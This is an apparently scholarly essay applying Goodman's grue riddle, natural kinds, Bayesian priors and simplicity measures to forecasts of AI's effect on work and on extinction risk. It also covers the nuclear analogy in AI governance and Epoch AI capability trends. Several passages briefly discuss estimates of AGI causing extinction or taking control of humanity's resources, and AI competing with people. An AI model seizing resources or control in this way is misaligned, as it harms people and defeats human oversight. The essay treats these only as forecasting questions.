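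The bias toward continuity is sometimes useful, because most predicted breaks do not happen and the rule excludes every arbitrary one. But a forecaster should not cite a predicate's poor entrenchment as evidence against a break, because the predicate would be poorly entrenched whether or not the break was coming.

### Objections and replies

In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, Kahane (1965) argued that the theory does not solve the riddle. He offered two kinds of counterexample, one against the whole theory and the other against essential parts of it. Goodman's rules were more complicated then, and he later replaced them with the single overriding rule described above. Between 1974 and 1982, the philosopher Andrzej Zabludowski published further counterexamples, and Goodman and his colleague Joseph Ullian answered them in turn. In *A Query on Entrenchment*, Creath called the defense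 by Goodman's side ingenious but thought that one obstacle to applying the theory remained.

A more common complaint is that a predicate's history of use is an accident, and an accident can't make an inference valid. If English speakers had happened to project "grue" for centuries, then under the theory we should project "grue". Goodman accepted this, writing that we have the predicates we do through "chance choices sanctified by habit", and argued that the alternatives rely on habit as well.

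In a 1960 exchange with Goodman, the philosophers Barker and Achinstein proposed that "green" is better than "grue" because a painter can represent green with a single pigment, while representing grue takes green paint for the period before t and blue paint for the period after. Goodman replied that a painter could agree to represent grue in a single picture by black and white cross-hatching. The only thing wrong with this is that people are not used to it. Barker and Achinstein's test therefore works only if it is already restricted to familiar kinds of picture, and Goodman thought that anyone who relies on familiarity might as well do so openly. Dorst argues that the same reply works against many other criteria, since a determined opponent can give the words in any of them a nonstandard meaning.

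Goodman's reply is strong for "green" and "grue", where habit is all that anyone can find to separate them. It does much less for the dispute about work, where both sides use the same established words, such as "machine", "cheaper" and "hire", and agree on what they mean. They disagree about whether employers would go on hiring people if machines could do everything for less, and the entrenchment of those words cannot settle that question.

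Some philosophers hope to define projectible predicates by psychological findings about which classes people are disposed to project, instead of by accidents of history. *Goodman and the Project of a Constructional Definition of “Valid Induction”* (2018) rejects this, arguing that a definition of valid induction must preserve people's actual inductive practice as far as possible and so must include entrenchment. Psychology may help to adjust the definition but cannot replace it. Goodman thought that a psychological explanation, if anyone found one, would show why people first chose the predicates they did, without undermining his theory.

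Dorst's own objection is that nobody can find out which predicates are entrenched without first solving a problem of the same kind. To count past projections of the class of green things, one has to know that people meant that class when they said "green". But everything they examined and called green was also grue. Asking them for a definition doesn't help, because it will use other words that raise the same doubt. Dorst connects this to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If a person has only ever added numbers below 57, nothing they have done shows whether by "plus" they meant addition or a function that matches addition for those numbers and gives 5 in all other cases.

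Ian Hacking, whom Dorst counts among the few philosophers sympathetic to entrenchment, separates Goodman's puzzle from Wittgenstein's. In *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of ‘Grue’*, he treats Goodman's question as one about the future and Wittgenstein's as one about meaning, such as whether a person's past use of "green" might have meant grue. Dorst can accept this distinction and keep his objection, because he holds that Goodman's answer about the future depends on an answer about meaning.

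This problem worries few people when it concerns colors, but it has practical consequences for "machine." Suppose an economist in 1930 wrote that machines always leave people work to do. The economist may have meant every device that does work, or only devices that need someone to direct them. Every machine of the time needed someone to direct it, so the economist's examples fit both readings. The entrenched generalization covers an AI system that sets its own tasks only on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, a century of projections leaves the case of AI open. Anyone counting the projections has to choose a reading first, and much of the disagreement among forecasters is about that choice.

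Dorst also points out that the rule cannot justify itself. "Entrenched hypotheses are projectible" has a rival built like grue, which agrees with it until some future date and reverses it afterward. One could reject the rival because its predicate is poorly entrenched, but that assumes the very rule being questioned. Dorst does not consider the problem crippling. Goodman never offered a guarantee that old habits of projection would keep working, since he thought none was possible.

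Goodman's rules rate generalizations without regard to how anyone will use them. In *Technology and Goodman's Paradox*, Nordin takes the user's decision into account. Nordin applies variants of the grue hypothesis to technology and argues that Goodman's paradox raises several problems, which need different answers. The paper concludes, among other things, that there is room for rational decisions and that the solutions to the paradoxes in technology lie in the practical choice situation.

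## Similarity and natural kinds

Goodman's rule cannot tell a reasoned break hypothesis from an arbitrary grue-like one, because people have seldom projected the predicates in either. The theory of kinds is meant to do better by relying on the things themselves instead of the history of the words for them. A kind is a class whose members share properties for a common reason, so we can learn about the rest by studying some of them. Green emeralds belong to one kind, which is supposed to be why "green" is projectible. A forecaster who accepts the theory has to decide which kind AI belongs to.

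In a passage that *Natural Kinds and Projectible Predicates* quotes, Goodman suggested that entrenchment might help to tell genuine kinds from artificial ones. Philosophers who put kinds first reverse the order of explanation. They think people got into the habit of projecting "green" because green things really are alike.

### Quine's sense of similarity

Quine (1969) proposed that a predicate is projectible if it is true of all and only the things of a kind, and he explained kinds by similarity. Two green emeralds, for example, are more alike than two grue emeralds of which one is green and the other blue. This seems obvious, but Quine admitted that science had no respectable general notion of similarity, which he thought was what made grue a puzzle. He held that people are born with a rough sense, shaped by evolution, of which qualities are close to each other.

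Our inborn sense of similarity is not very reliable. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, collects psychological findings that show how it misleads. People say that an ellipse is like a circle but seldom that a circle is like an ellipse, although resemblance ought to hold equally in both directions. They also give shared features more weight when judging how similar two things are than when judging how different they are, so a person could answer "very" to both "How similar is AI to nuclear weapons?" and "How different is AI from nuclear weapons?" Hatef also points out that evolution favored a sense of similarity that helped people survive, which need not be one that finds the real divisions in nature.

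Quine expected science to replace this inborn sense of similarity with theory as it matured, and chemistry has done so. Color played a large part in early classifications of the elements, but the periodic table orders them by atomic number, an invisible property that accounts for how they react. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology, so forecasters who liken AI to electricity or the atomic bomb are still relying mostly on apparent similarity.

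Relying on science to tell us which predicates are fit for induction may also be circular, because scientists use induction to find out. Hatef replies that our reason for trusting scientific kinds comes from philosophical arguments that they are real, such as the argument that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. He concedes that this works only if those arguments do not depend on induction.

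### What holds a kind together

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, explains the shared features of a natural kind by their causes. In his model, the biological species, members tend to share a cluster of features of body and behavior, and interbreeding is one of the mechanisms that keep the cluster together. No single feature is essential. Some animals fall between two species because new species form out of old ones, and a definition that left no borderline cases would misdescribe evolution. By the same reasoning, the question of whether AI is a general-purpose technology may have no exact answer, and a forecaster doesn't need one.

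Not every class has such a mechanism. Boyd contrasts "gene" with "fish fork". Biologists use "gene" to predict and explain, so its definition has to follow the causes they discover. The definition of "fish fork" depends on table manners and can be largely arbitrary, because nobody needs it for induction. Being legally married in New York State falls in between. The legal definition involves consent, which matters to psychology, but also properly ordained clergy, which is more a matter of convention. Many classes of manufactured things are mixtures of this sort.

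Boyd concluded that a judgment of projectibility is nearly always a judgment of plausibility in light of the best confirmed theories, and that new evidence can overturn such judgments. The theory of kinds therefore cannot supply a fixed list of good predicates. But we can use it to ask what causes the members of any class to share the property we want to project, and whether that cause is also present in the new case.

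Ian Hacking objected that social categories differ from natural kinds because people change in response to how others classify them. Boyd accepted that classification can have large effects but held that these are ordinary causes and effects, so a social category can still be a natural kind. If governments classify AI as a weapon, they may put military agencies in charge of it and keep research secret, which would make AI more like a weapon. Forecasters who compare AI to weapons therefore have to account for the effect of the comparison on AI itself.

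In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) extended his doubts to the whole subject, holding that some classifications are more natural than others but that "there is no such thing as a natural kind". This does little to undermine forecasting, which only requires that some classes be better than others.

David Lewis also thought that naturalness comes in degrees, but he was far more confident about the most natural classes. He thought that an elite minority of classes follow objective sameness and difference in nature, and that physics discovers the most elite of them. On this view, "green" is better suited to induction than "grue" because it is closer to the elite classes. But physics doesn't use "technology", "weapon" or "job", and nobody knows how to measure how far each of them is from the classes that physics does use.

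### A geometric test

The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors tried to make similarity exact by treating qualities as dimensions of a space and similarity as closeness within it. Colors, for example, occupy a space whose dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. On his account, a natural property is a convex region, one that contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. If two shades are green, so are the shades between them. To plot grue we have to add a dimension for the date of examination. A green stone examined in 2029 and a blue one examined in 2035 are both grue, but the point halfway between them, a turquoise stone examined in 2032, is not, so grue is not a natural property.

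To apply the same test to work, suppose we plot technologies by the share of all tasks they can do and the amount of work they leave for people.

- "Leaves people work" covers every point where some work remains, and this region is convex.
- "Leaves people work until it can do all work" is convex as well. Draw a line from any machine that does part of the work to one that does everything and leaves none. Each point in between does less than everything and leaves some work, as the predicate requires.
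- "Leaves people work if it comes into use before 2031, and otherwise leaves none" is not convex when we plot it against the date. A machine of 2029 that leaves a lot of work satisfies it, and so does a machine of 2035 that leaves none, but the halfway point, a machine of 2032 that leaves a moderate amount, does not.

Convexity therefore separates the break hypothesis that people defend from the arbitrary copy of grue. Entrenchment could not separate them. However, the separation has little to do with economics. The break hypothesis passes because a machine that can do everything lies at the edge of the diagram. If we lower the threshold to nine-tenths of all tasks, the region is no longer convex, although the new hypothesis is hardly stranger than the old one. Gärdenfors also treats convexity as only a necessary condition, so a predicate can pass the test without being projectible.

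Whether a concept is convex in Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces depends on the choice of dimensions. Researchers construct these spaces largely from people's judgments of similarity, and for someone whose basic qualities were grue and bleen, grue would be convex. Gärdenfors replies that evolution has fitted our mental spaces to the world. But evolution can favor people who see animals that are not there, because a hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses only a few minutes, while one who misses a real bear may die. Many people's concept of a ghost is probably convex, though ghosts do not exist. To explain why projecting some convex concepts works, we have to add that they match real divisions in the world, and then the match, rather than convexity, justifies the projection.

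### Four classes that might include AI

Boyd's question gives a different answer for each of the classes that forecasters use.

"Technology" is the loosest of these categories. Its members have little in common except that people made them for some purpose. Humanity has plausibly survived them because the damage from any one device is usually local and people can stop using it. If so, then among AI systems, the record of survival extends only to those that people can switch off and whose failures stay local, even though the others are also technologies.

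"General-purpose technology" is a more unified class. Because such a technology is useful in many places, people invent other things that depend on it, and these make it more useful. Since the supporting inventions take time, this one mechanism can explain both a slow start and large effects later, which makes the class a reasonable basis for forecasting growth and adoption. But the mechanism doesn't involve catastrophe, so it doesn't support the 3.8 percent chance that Laplace's rule gave for this class.

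Governments usually count nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as "weapons of mass destruction". These weapons kill by entirely different means. They belong to one class partly because they can kill so many people and partly because governments have decided to treat them alike. An AI system could enter the class because it could cause deaths on that scale, or because governments decided to treat it the same way.

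The class "agent more capable than its makers" comes closest to what worries people about advanced AI, but it has almost no members. Chess programs beat the people who wrote them, but they can only choose chess moves. Some forecasters therefore widen the class to include species, and use the extinction of less intelligent species as a precedent. People drove many of those species extinct by hunting them and turning their habitats into farms. The precedent applies to AI only if a more capable system would compete with people for the things they need. Those who expect AI to be dangerous often argue that it would, but the extinctions are no evidence for this, since none involved AI.

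Forecasts about AGI vary with the reference class, meaning the set of past cases used to estimate a probability. Freitas Groff (2023) examined a range of reference classes and found that they implied a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070. The estimates for AGI control over the resources that humans now hold were generally much higher, from 5 to 60 percent. Freitas Groff concluded that the classes justify concern about AGI but that most of them do not make doom more likely than not. The estimates vary too widely to settle on one number, and averaging them would help only if each class were about equally good at grouping cases that share the relevant property.

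### The nuclear analogy

Writers on AI governance have developed the comparison with nuclear technology more fully than any other. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the first years of the atomic bomb, and others study Cold War strategy, international institutions or the regulation of nuclear power plants. So the precedent belongs to several classes. Reactors and warheads both split atoms, but people worry about accidents when they license reactors and about war when they negotiate over warheads.

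Critics of the analogy have a long list of differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is software, which is hard to detect, and private companies lead its development. There is also no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that much of the literature does not need a close resemblance, and she identifies three such uses:

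- Writers borrow concepts. Some have adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Here the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters each power from seeking superintelligence alone.
- They take warnings from failures, such as the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of dangerous nuclear activities. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.
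- They cite the boldness of the early nuclear proposals to show that governments have seriously considered radical measures before.

Warning that rivals will reject any AI agreement that preserves one country's lead means projecting from the Baruch Plan, and like any projection, this needs a reason that applies to both cases. There is a fairly good one, because states have the same motive to refuse a permanent disadvantage whatever the technology. Borrowing a concept, or pointing out that statesmen once took a bold idea seriously, does not commit anyone to a forecast.

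The analogy between nuclear technology and AI works best when applied one property at a time. Inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, and several writers propose controlling the advanced chips used to train AI in the same way. Chips are also physical objects supplied by a small number of firms, so part of the reason tracking works for nuclear materials applies to them too. But chips emit no radiation, which makes them harder to find. And once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up a finished AI system, anyone can copy them, which is impossible with uranium.

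Some works in the review acknowledge that there has been only one nuclear age, and that nobody can rerun it to see what would have happened otherwise. But a small sample, even a single case, can be enough when we have independent grounds to think the class is uniform. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith, whom Hatef quotes, notes that one sample of copper is enough to show that copper conducts electricity, because copper is uniform in that respect. Similarly, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with a fairly small number of oil drops, and physicists applied the result to every electron.

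Some lessons from nuclear history come closer to this standard, while others fall well short. The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and he inferred that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory with the same level of security. He relied on a single case, but the reasons for the leak are general, since many scientists have to know such ideas and rival governments want them. By contrast, the Baruch Plan failed partly because of the early Cold War and American domestic politics, so it would be rash to conclude that international control of a dangerous technology always fails.

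### Kinds and small samples

The record of major technologies is larger than one case but still small, and the choice of class may matter most for records of this size. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, argue that a class does not have to be natural for induction to work. Suppose someone marks 3,000 of 10,000 objects, chosen by lottery. The marked objects have nothing else in common, but a random sample of 100 will contain about 30 of them, so the sample is a good guide to how common the mark is. This requires that the sampling is random and that drawing an object into the sample does not change its other properties. Grue fails even when both conditions hold, because the sampled stones are grue by being green and the others are grue only if they are blue.

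The approach also handles gerrymandered predicates built from a list. One example is "is the wheel, or the printing press, or any other of the 24 general-purpose technologies, or else destroys civilization". All 24 satisfy it, so someone who projected it carelessly would conclude that the next general-purpose technology will destroy civilization. Thorn and Schurz block this inference because our only ground for applying the predicate to the 24 is that they are on the list, and we know that nothing outside the sample is on it.

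They then ran a simulation to test whether natural classes still have some advantage. Each simulated world held a million objects with four measurable qualities. The objects clustered around eight randomly placed prototypes, much as animals cluster into species. They divided the objects into eight categories in two ways. The first cut the range of a single quality into eight equal slices, ignoring the clusters. The second grouped the sampled objects by overall closeness and then put every other object in the nearest group. For each of six sample sizes, they simulated 100,000 worlds and measured how far the share of objects in each category differed between the sample and the whole world.

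The error was lower for the natural categories in small samples, but this advantage faded as the samples grew. A large random sample is representative however its members are categorized, whereas bad categories are more likely to cause errors in a small one. The difference was small, but Thorn and Schurz expect it to matter a great deal to creatures whose survival depends on inferences from few cases.

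A record of a few dozen major technologies is a small sample, so the result gives a modest reason to look for natural classes before projecting from that record. The simulation measured how common each category was, but a forecaster usually wants to know whether the members of a category share some further property, such as not destroying civilization. The advantage also appeared in worlds where the objects formed clusters, and nobody has shown that technologies do. Finally, the method assigns every object to its nearest group, however distant. Similarly, a forecaster who asks which past technology AI most resembles will always get an answer, even if AI resembles none of them closely.

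### Whether AI has a reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) draw the more radical conclusion that AI-caused extinction has no usable reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and the estimate may vary by about 20 percent with the choice of data. Geopolitical events are harder to classify, and AI-caused extinction is harder still. They grant that this is a difference of degree, since no event has a single correct class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

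An unprecedented event can still be forecast, as their own example of asteroids shows. Astronomers have never directly observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can estimate how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises. Large and small asteroids belong to one kind for this purpose because the same physics governs both. AI lacks a similar relation between the minor failures people have seen and a catastrophe. If researchers established one, the minor failures would become evidence about a catastrophe.

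The usual reply is that every event falls under some class. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, made this point about Greece's possible exit from the euro. No country had ever left the euro, but a Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency. Tetlock is right, but an unexamined emerald also falls under some class, and the riddle is about which class to use. The reply succeeds only for an event in a class whose members share more than a label, as failed negotiations may.

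*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts even without a clear reference class. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on the site gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They had reached 45 percent by 28 January and 70 percent by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts summarized a confusing stream of reports while some commentators were still denying that an invasion would happen. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, where news about the particular case arrives every week, but it is weaker for extinction, where, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, little evidence arrives that could change anyone's mind. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, and their median estimates for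 AI-caused extinction by 2100 were still 3 percent and 0.38 percent respectively.

Numbers also let people find inconsistencies that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide, as one of the Metaculus product manager's examples happens to show. A person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-assisted attack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise that estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of coming to believe one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today.

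The lack of a good reference class undermines confident low estimates as much as confident high ones. The Metaculus product manager notes that Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would increase the risk, and asks by how much. Their claim is also a projection, and supporting it requires a class of past restrictions that backfired because of features a restriction on AI would share.

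## Simplicity and prior probabilities

Forecasters who cannot agree on a class for AI can still give each rival generalization a probability and revise it as cases come in. Bayes's theorem fixes how large the revision should be. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, which is its probability before the evidence at hand. Its likelihood is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. For two hypotheses A and B,

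odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before it × (likelihood of A ÷ likelihood of B).

The philosopher Elliott Sober used Bayes' theorem to restate Goodman's riddle in *No Model, No Inference*. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both imply that the emeralds examined so far are green. Each hypothesis therefore has a likelihood of 1, and the observations don't change the odds between them. If the green hypothesis is more probable today, it was already more probable before anyone had examined an emerald.

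### Twenty-four technologies

Suppose that all 24 general-purpose technologies listed by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar left people work to do. A forecaster starts with a probability of 0.9 for continuity ("technologies leave people work to do") and 0.1 for the break hypothesis ("technologies leave people work to do until one can do all work"), so the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of continuity. Both hypotheses imply all 24 outcomes, so the odds stay 9 to 1. They would be the same after two cases or 10,000, so disputes about how to count technologies don't affect this comparison.

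The same cases count heavily against other hypotheses. If each outcome had been a coin flip, the chance of 24 good outcomes in a row would have been 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. The forecaster might have begun 98 percent sure of coin flips and divided the other 2 percent between continuity and the break in the same 9 to 1 ratio.

| Hypothesis | Before the 24 cases | After them |
|---|---|---|
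| Each outcome is a coin flip | 98% | 0.0003% |
| Continuity | 1.8% | 90% |
| Break | 0.2% | 10% |

The record has made the break hypothesis fifty times more probable. Goodman held that a generalization like the one about grue gains no support from its instances. Sober disagrees, because observing what a hypothesis implies always raises its probability, unless the observation was certain beforehand. He measures support by the size of the rise. By that measure, continuity gained more support than the break, about 88 percentage points against about 10, but only because continuity started out nine times as probable.

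Past cases do count against hypotheses that predicted a break among those cases. Suppose the forecaster had instead spread the 0.1 evenly over a hundred hypotheses, each of which placed the end of the pattern at a different one of the next hundred technologies. After 24 good outcomes, 24 of these hypotheses would be false, and the odds in favor of continuity would rise from 9 to 1 to about 12 to 1. Past cases count in this way against the view that the power loom would end work, but not against the view that the break will come with a machine that can do all work, since no such machine is among the 24.

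### Forecasting the next case

A forecaster usually cares more about the next technology than about all of them, and Sober showed that the evidence can bear on these two questions differently. He imagined someone who fills an urn with a thousand balls, drawing each at random from a source that is half red and half green. If 250 balls then come out of the urn and all are green, it becomes far more probable that every ball in the urn is green. But the next ball still has a 50 percent chance of being green, because each ball got its color independently of the others. (Sober puts each ball back after drawing it, which spoils the example. A ball can then come up twice, and the chance of green rises to about 60 percent. The balls have to stay out.)

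Technologies could be like the balls. If each of 25 technologies had an independent, even chance of leaving people with work, the probability that all 25 would do so would rise from 1 in 33 million to 1 in 2 after the first 24 had done so. But the probability that the 25th would do so would be 1 in 2 throughout.

Past cases bear on the next one only if something connects them. Sober measures the connection by covariance, which is the probability that the record and the prediction are both true, minus the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose a pessimist initially gave a 10 percent chance that the first 24 technologies would all leave people with work, and a 20 percent chance that the 25th would. If she treated the two as independent, she would give both together a 2 percent chance. The record raises her probability for the 25th only if she gave both together more than 2 percent,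 and raises it above one half only if she gave them more than 5 percent. Laplace's rule builds in a connection by assuming that every case has the same unknown chance of a good outcome.

The record alone cannot show whether the connection exists or supply the 0.9. Sober doubts that a general hypothesis has an objective prior unless a chance process made it true, and no such process, like a draw from an urn, produced the laws of nature. If the 0.9 is only someone's degree of confidence, it gives other people no reason to agree. He concludes that priors worth using rest on substantive theories about the world, such as the theory that emeralds share a structure that determines their color.

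### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some people infer that one prior is as good as another, citing the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. A small version is easy to prove. If each technology either leaves people work or does not, 25 technologies have 2²⁵ possible sequences of outcomes. Exactly two of these begin with 24 technologies that leave people work, and they differ only in the 25th. A forecaster who projects the pattern is right in one and wrong in the other, and so is a forecaster who expects a reversal. Every other possible record of the first 24 also has two continuations, so every forecasting rule is right about the 25th in exactly half of all the sequences.

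This average gives every sequence equal weight, which amounts to assuming that each outcome is a coin flip. The 24 cases count against that assumption by a factor of 17 million. A forecaster who starts out 98 percent sure of it will abandon it, as in the table above, and only one who is completely certain of it will learn nothing. So the theorems show that a forecaster has to favor some sequences over others before seeing any cases, not that all forecasting rules work equally well in the actual world or that green and grue deserve equal priors. The most popular approach is to favor simple sequences.

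### Simplicity as description length

A forecaster can define simplicity exactly by writing each hypothesis in a fixed language, such as a programming language, and counting the bits in its shortest description. The forecaster then halves the prior for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of 1,024 to 1. The 9 to 1 odds in the example correspond to a difference of about 3.2 bits, less than it takes to specify one letter of the alphabet.

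Suppose the language has 1,024 words, including the names of years, and each word adds ten bits to a hypothesis. Adding "until 2031" to "technologies leave people work to do" adds 20 bits, so the prior odds favor continuity over this dated break by about a million to 1. Adding "until one can do all work" adds 60 bits, which makes the odds about a billion billion to 1. The method therefore makes the arbitrary date about a trillion times more probable than the condition supported by an economic argument, because it counts only words and ignores the argument.

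The choice of language can also reverse which hypothesis is shorter. We can call a technology *sparing* if it cannot do all work and leaves people some, or if it can do all work and leaves them none. The break hypothesis is then "technologies are sparing". Someone who grew up with this word would have to express continuity as "technologies are sparing until one can do all work, and then they are not". As with Goodman's green and grue, each hypothesis is shorter in the language that takes its predicate as basic.

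Scorzato describes an extreme form of the trick. A theorist can always invent a symbol, Ξ, that stands for all of a theory's assumptions, and write the whole theory as Ξ = 0. Every theory can then be made equally short, including conspiracy theories.

Computer scientists have a partial answer. A translator between two programming languages has a fixed length, so the shortest descriptions of anything in the two languages differ by at most that length. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applies this to grue. Someone whose language has only "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" once and then reuse the definition. Because this adds only a constant length, he calls grue a "small-n effect" that matters less as learning problems become more complicated. He does not regard this as a solution, and he accepts that vocabulary could still matter for predicting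 the color of emeralds. He thinks the question of why green suits the world better than grue is mostly about the world, and that no analysis of language will answer it.

The record of technologies is a small sample, holding at most 24 bits if each of its 24 outcomes is either good or bad. The clause "until one can do all work" takes 60 bits to state in one vocabulary and none in another, so the choice of vocabulary matters more than the entire record.

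### Simplicity as a short list

Aaronson also discusses a defense of simplicity that does not need simple hypotheses to be more probable. It comes from the theory of probably approximately correct learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. A hypothesis that is wrong about one technology in five has a chance of 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5 percent, of matching 24 randomly drawn cases. If a forecaster starts with ten such hypotheses, the chance that any of them survives is under 5 percent. With a thousand, about five would survive by luck. In general, to be confident at level 1 − δ that every surviving hypothesis has an error rate below ε, it is enough to have

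(1/ε) × ln(number of hypotheses ÷ δ)

randomly drawn cases. Short descriptions are scarce, so anyone who considers only short ones starts with a short list, and a short list leaves little room for lucky survivors. This works in any language, provided that the forecaster fixes the list before seeing the cases.

The theorem covers only new cases that come from the same source as the old ones, which Aaronson calls its most serious drawback. He writes that it describes a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not a physicist like Leo Szilard, who made predictions about phenomena unlike anything yet observed. Continuity and the break hypothesis never disagree about technologies that cannot do all work, so under the theorem they count as one hypothesis with an error rate of zero. The theorem does not guarantee which of them is right about a machine that can do all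 work.

### Tying simplicity to measurement

Scorzato tries to defend description length as a measure of simplicity by restricting the languages in which a theory can be stated. He proposes that two formulations of a theory are equivalent only if they also agree about which quantities people can measure and how precisely. The complexity of a theory is then the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation. Ξ = 0 no longer automatically qualifies as an equivalent formulation, because no instrument measures Ξ.

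His argument needs a way to identify direct measurements, and he uses the margin of error. A thermometer may show 20 degrees, give or take one, but no single reading means "either about 20 or about 30". Suppose a technician examines a new emerald around the midnight when 2031 begins, using a color meter and a clock accurate to the minute. The result, green within a minute of midnight, is one small region of color and time. In terms of grue and bleen, it becomes two separate regions, "either grue or bleen", because the technician cannot tell whether the examination fell before or after midnight. So the technician measured color and time, and calculated grue from them. A theory that uses green is preferable because one that treats grue as directly measurable must either accept a wider margin of error, which makes it less accurate, or add another measurable quantity, which makes it longer.

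The weak point is Scorzato's claim that nobody could build an instrument that reads grue directly. Scorzato argues that people can choose their words freely but not what instruments can detect, and that a grue detector as precise as a color meter and a clock would require new laws of electrodynamics. That is true under the present laws, but a skeptic can construct grue-like rivals to those laws that also agree with every experiment before 2031. Scorzato can answer that scientists test a theory as a whole, including its assumptions about instruments. That is a reasonable description of science, but it makes the asymmetry between green and grue depend on accepted physics and not on simplicity alone.

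His proposal also has less effect on the dispute about work. He illustrates it with a satirical theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer could state this theory as briefly as the truth by inventing a word for all people except those. But every survey would then have to include a question about whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld, and surveys don't. "Sparing" is much easier to apply to the record, since everyone knows that no past technology could do all work. "Leaves people work to do" is not measured directly either. Statisticians calculate employment from interviews and payrolls, and both sides of the dispute use the same figures.

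The comparison therefore depends on the length of the assumptions in ordinary scientific language. Continuity seems simpler because the break hypothesis adds a clause, but this result can reverse if we follow Scorzato and count everything that scientists need to assume. He imagines two models of rockets, one derived from general physics with a single added assumption and the other short but unrelated to physics. The first is simpler overall, because scientists need general physics anyway. Similarly, to explain wages and the mechanization of farms, economists need a theory of why employers hire people. If that theory implies that hiring stops when machines do everything more cheaply, the break needs no added assumption, while continuity needs the assumption that technologies always leave people work. If the theory implies that people keep some advantage, continuity needs no added assumption.

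None of this gives a forecaster a prior probability. Scorzato does not claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and he defends his rule on the grounds that it matches the choices scientists agree on. Sober goes further and denies that simplicity is ever a basic reason for believing anything. He argues that when a simpler hypothesis is more probable, some fact about the subject makes it so, and once that fact is stated, simplicity gives no further reason to believe the hypothesis. Scorzato thinks Bayesians should drop needlessly complex hypotheses. This is safe only if they can restore a dropped hypothesis later, because Bayes's theorem can never raise a probability of zero.

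### How the 2024 acceleration earned acceptance

A hypothesis that predicts a break in a pattern may start with no evidence for the break and gain some when new cases arrive. Slate Star Codex illustrated the stage before such evidence arrives with an invented 1975 book, *No Limits to Bears*, whose graph matches the facts up to 2014 and then shows a catastrophic surge in bears. The example parodied the forecast in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) of a decline from around 2015. The observed data were about equally likely under that forecast and its rivals, so the good fit hardly changed the odds of a collapse. The blogger gave *The Limits to Growth* some credit for not predicting a collapse in 1990, but any further support had to come from the book's arguments.

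The pace of AI progress has gone beyond that stage. The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before that month and about 15 after it, and warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

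In April 2024, the hypothesis "8 points a year until this month and 15 from now on" would have looked like grue. It fitted the record as well as a steady 8 points a year did, and so did a change to 2 points or to 30. The hypotheses differed only in their predictions after that month. The table starts from 127, the score of that month's leading model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and extends the 8-point and 15-point rates from there.

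| Model | Release | Forecast at a steady 8 points a year | Forecast at 15 points a year | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 147 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 140 | 151 | 154 |

If such forecasts typically miss by about 4 points, GPT-5's score is about 75 times likelier under the break than under the steady rate. A forecaster who had put the odds at 100 to 1 against the break would now put them close to even after this one result. However, this calculation overstates the evidence for the break, because Epoch AI estimated the date and the new rate from data that already included these models.

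Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a fairer test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, measured how well each predicted models released over the following six months, and repeated this after adding each new observation. On three of four measures of capability, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning-model line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, an index based on a coding test called WeirdML, a single straight line did best. A real break there could have gone undetected, because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and only about a year of data predates reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where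 developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

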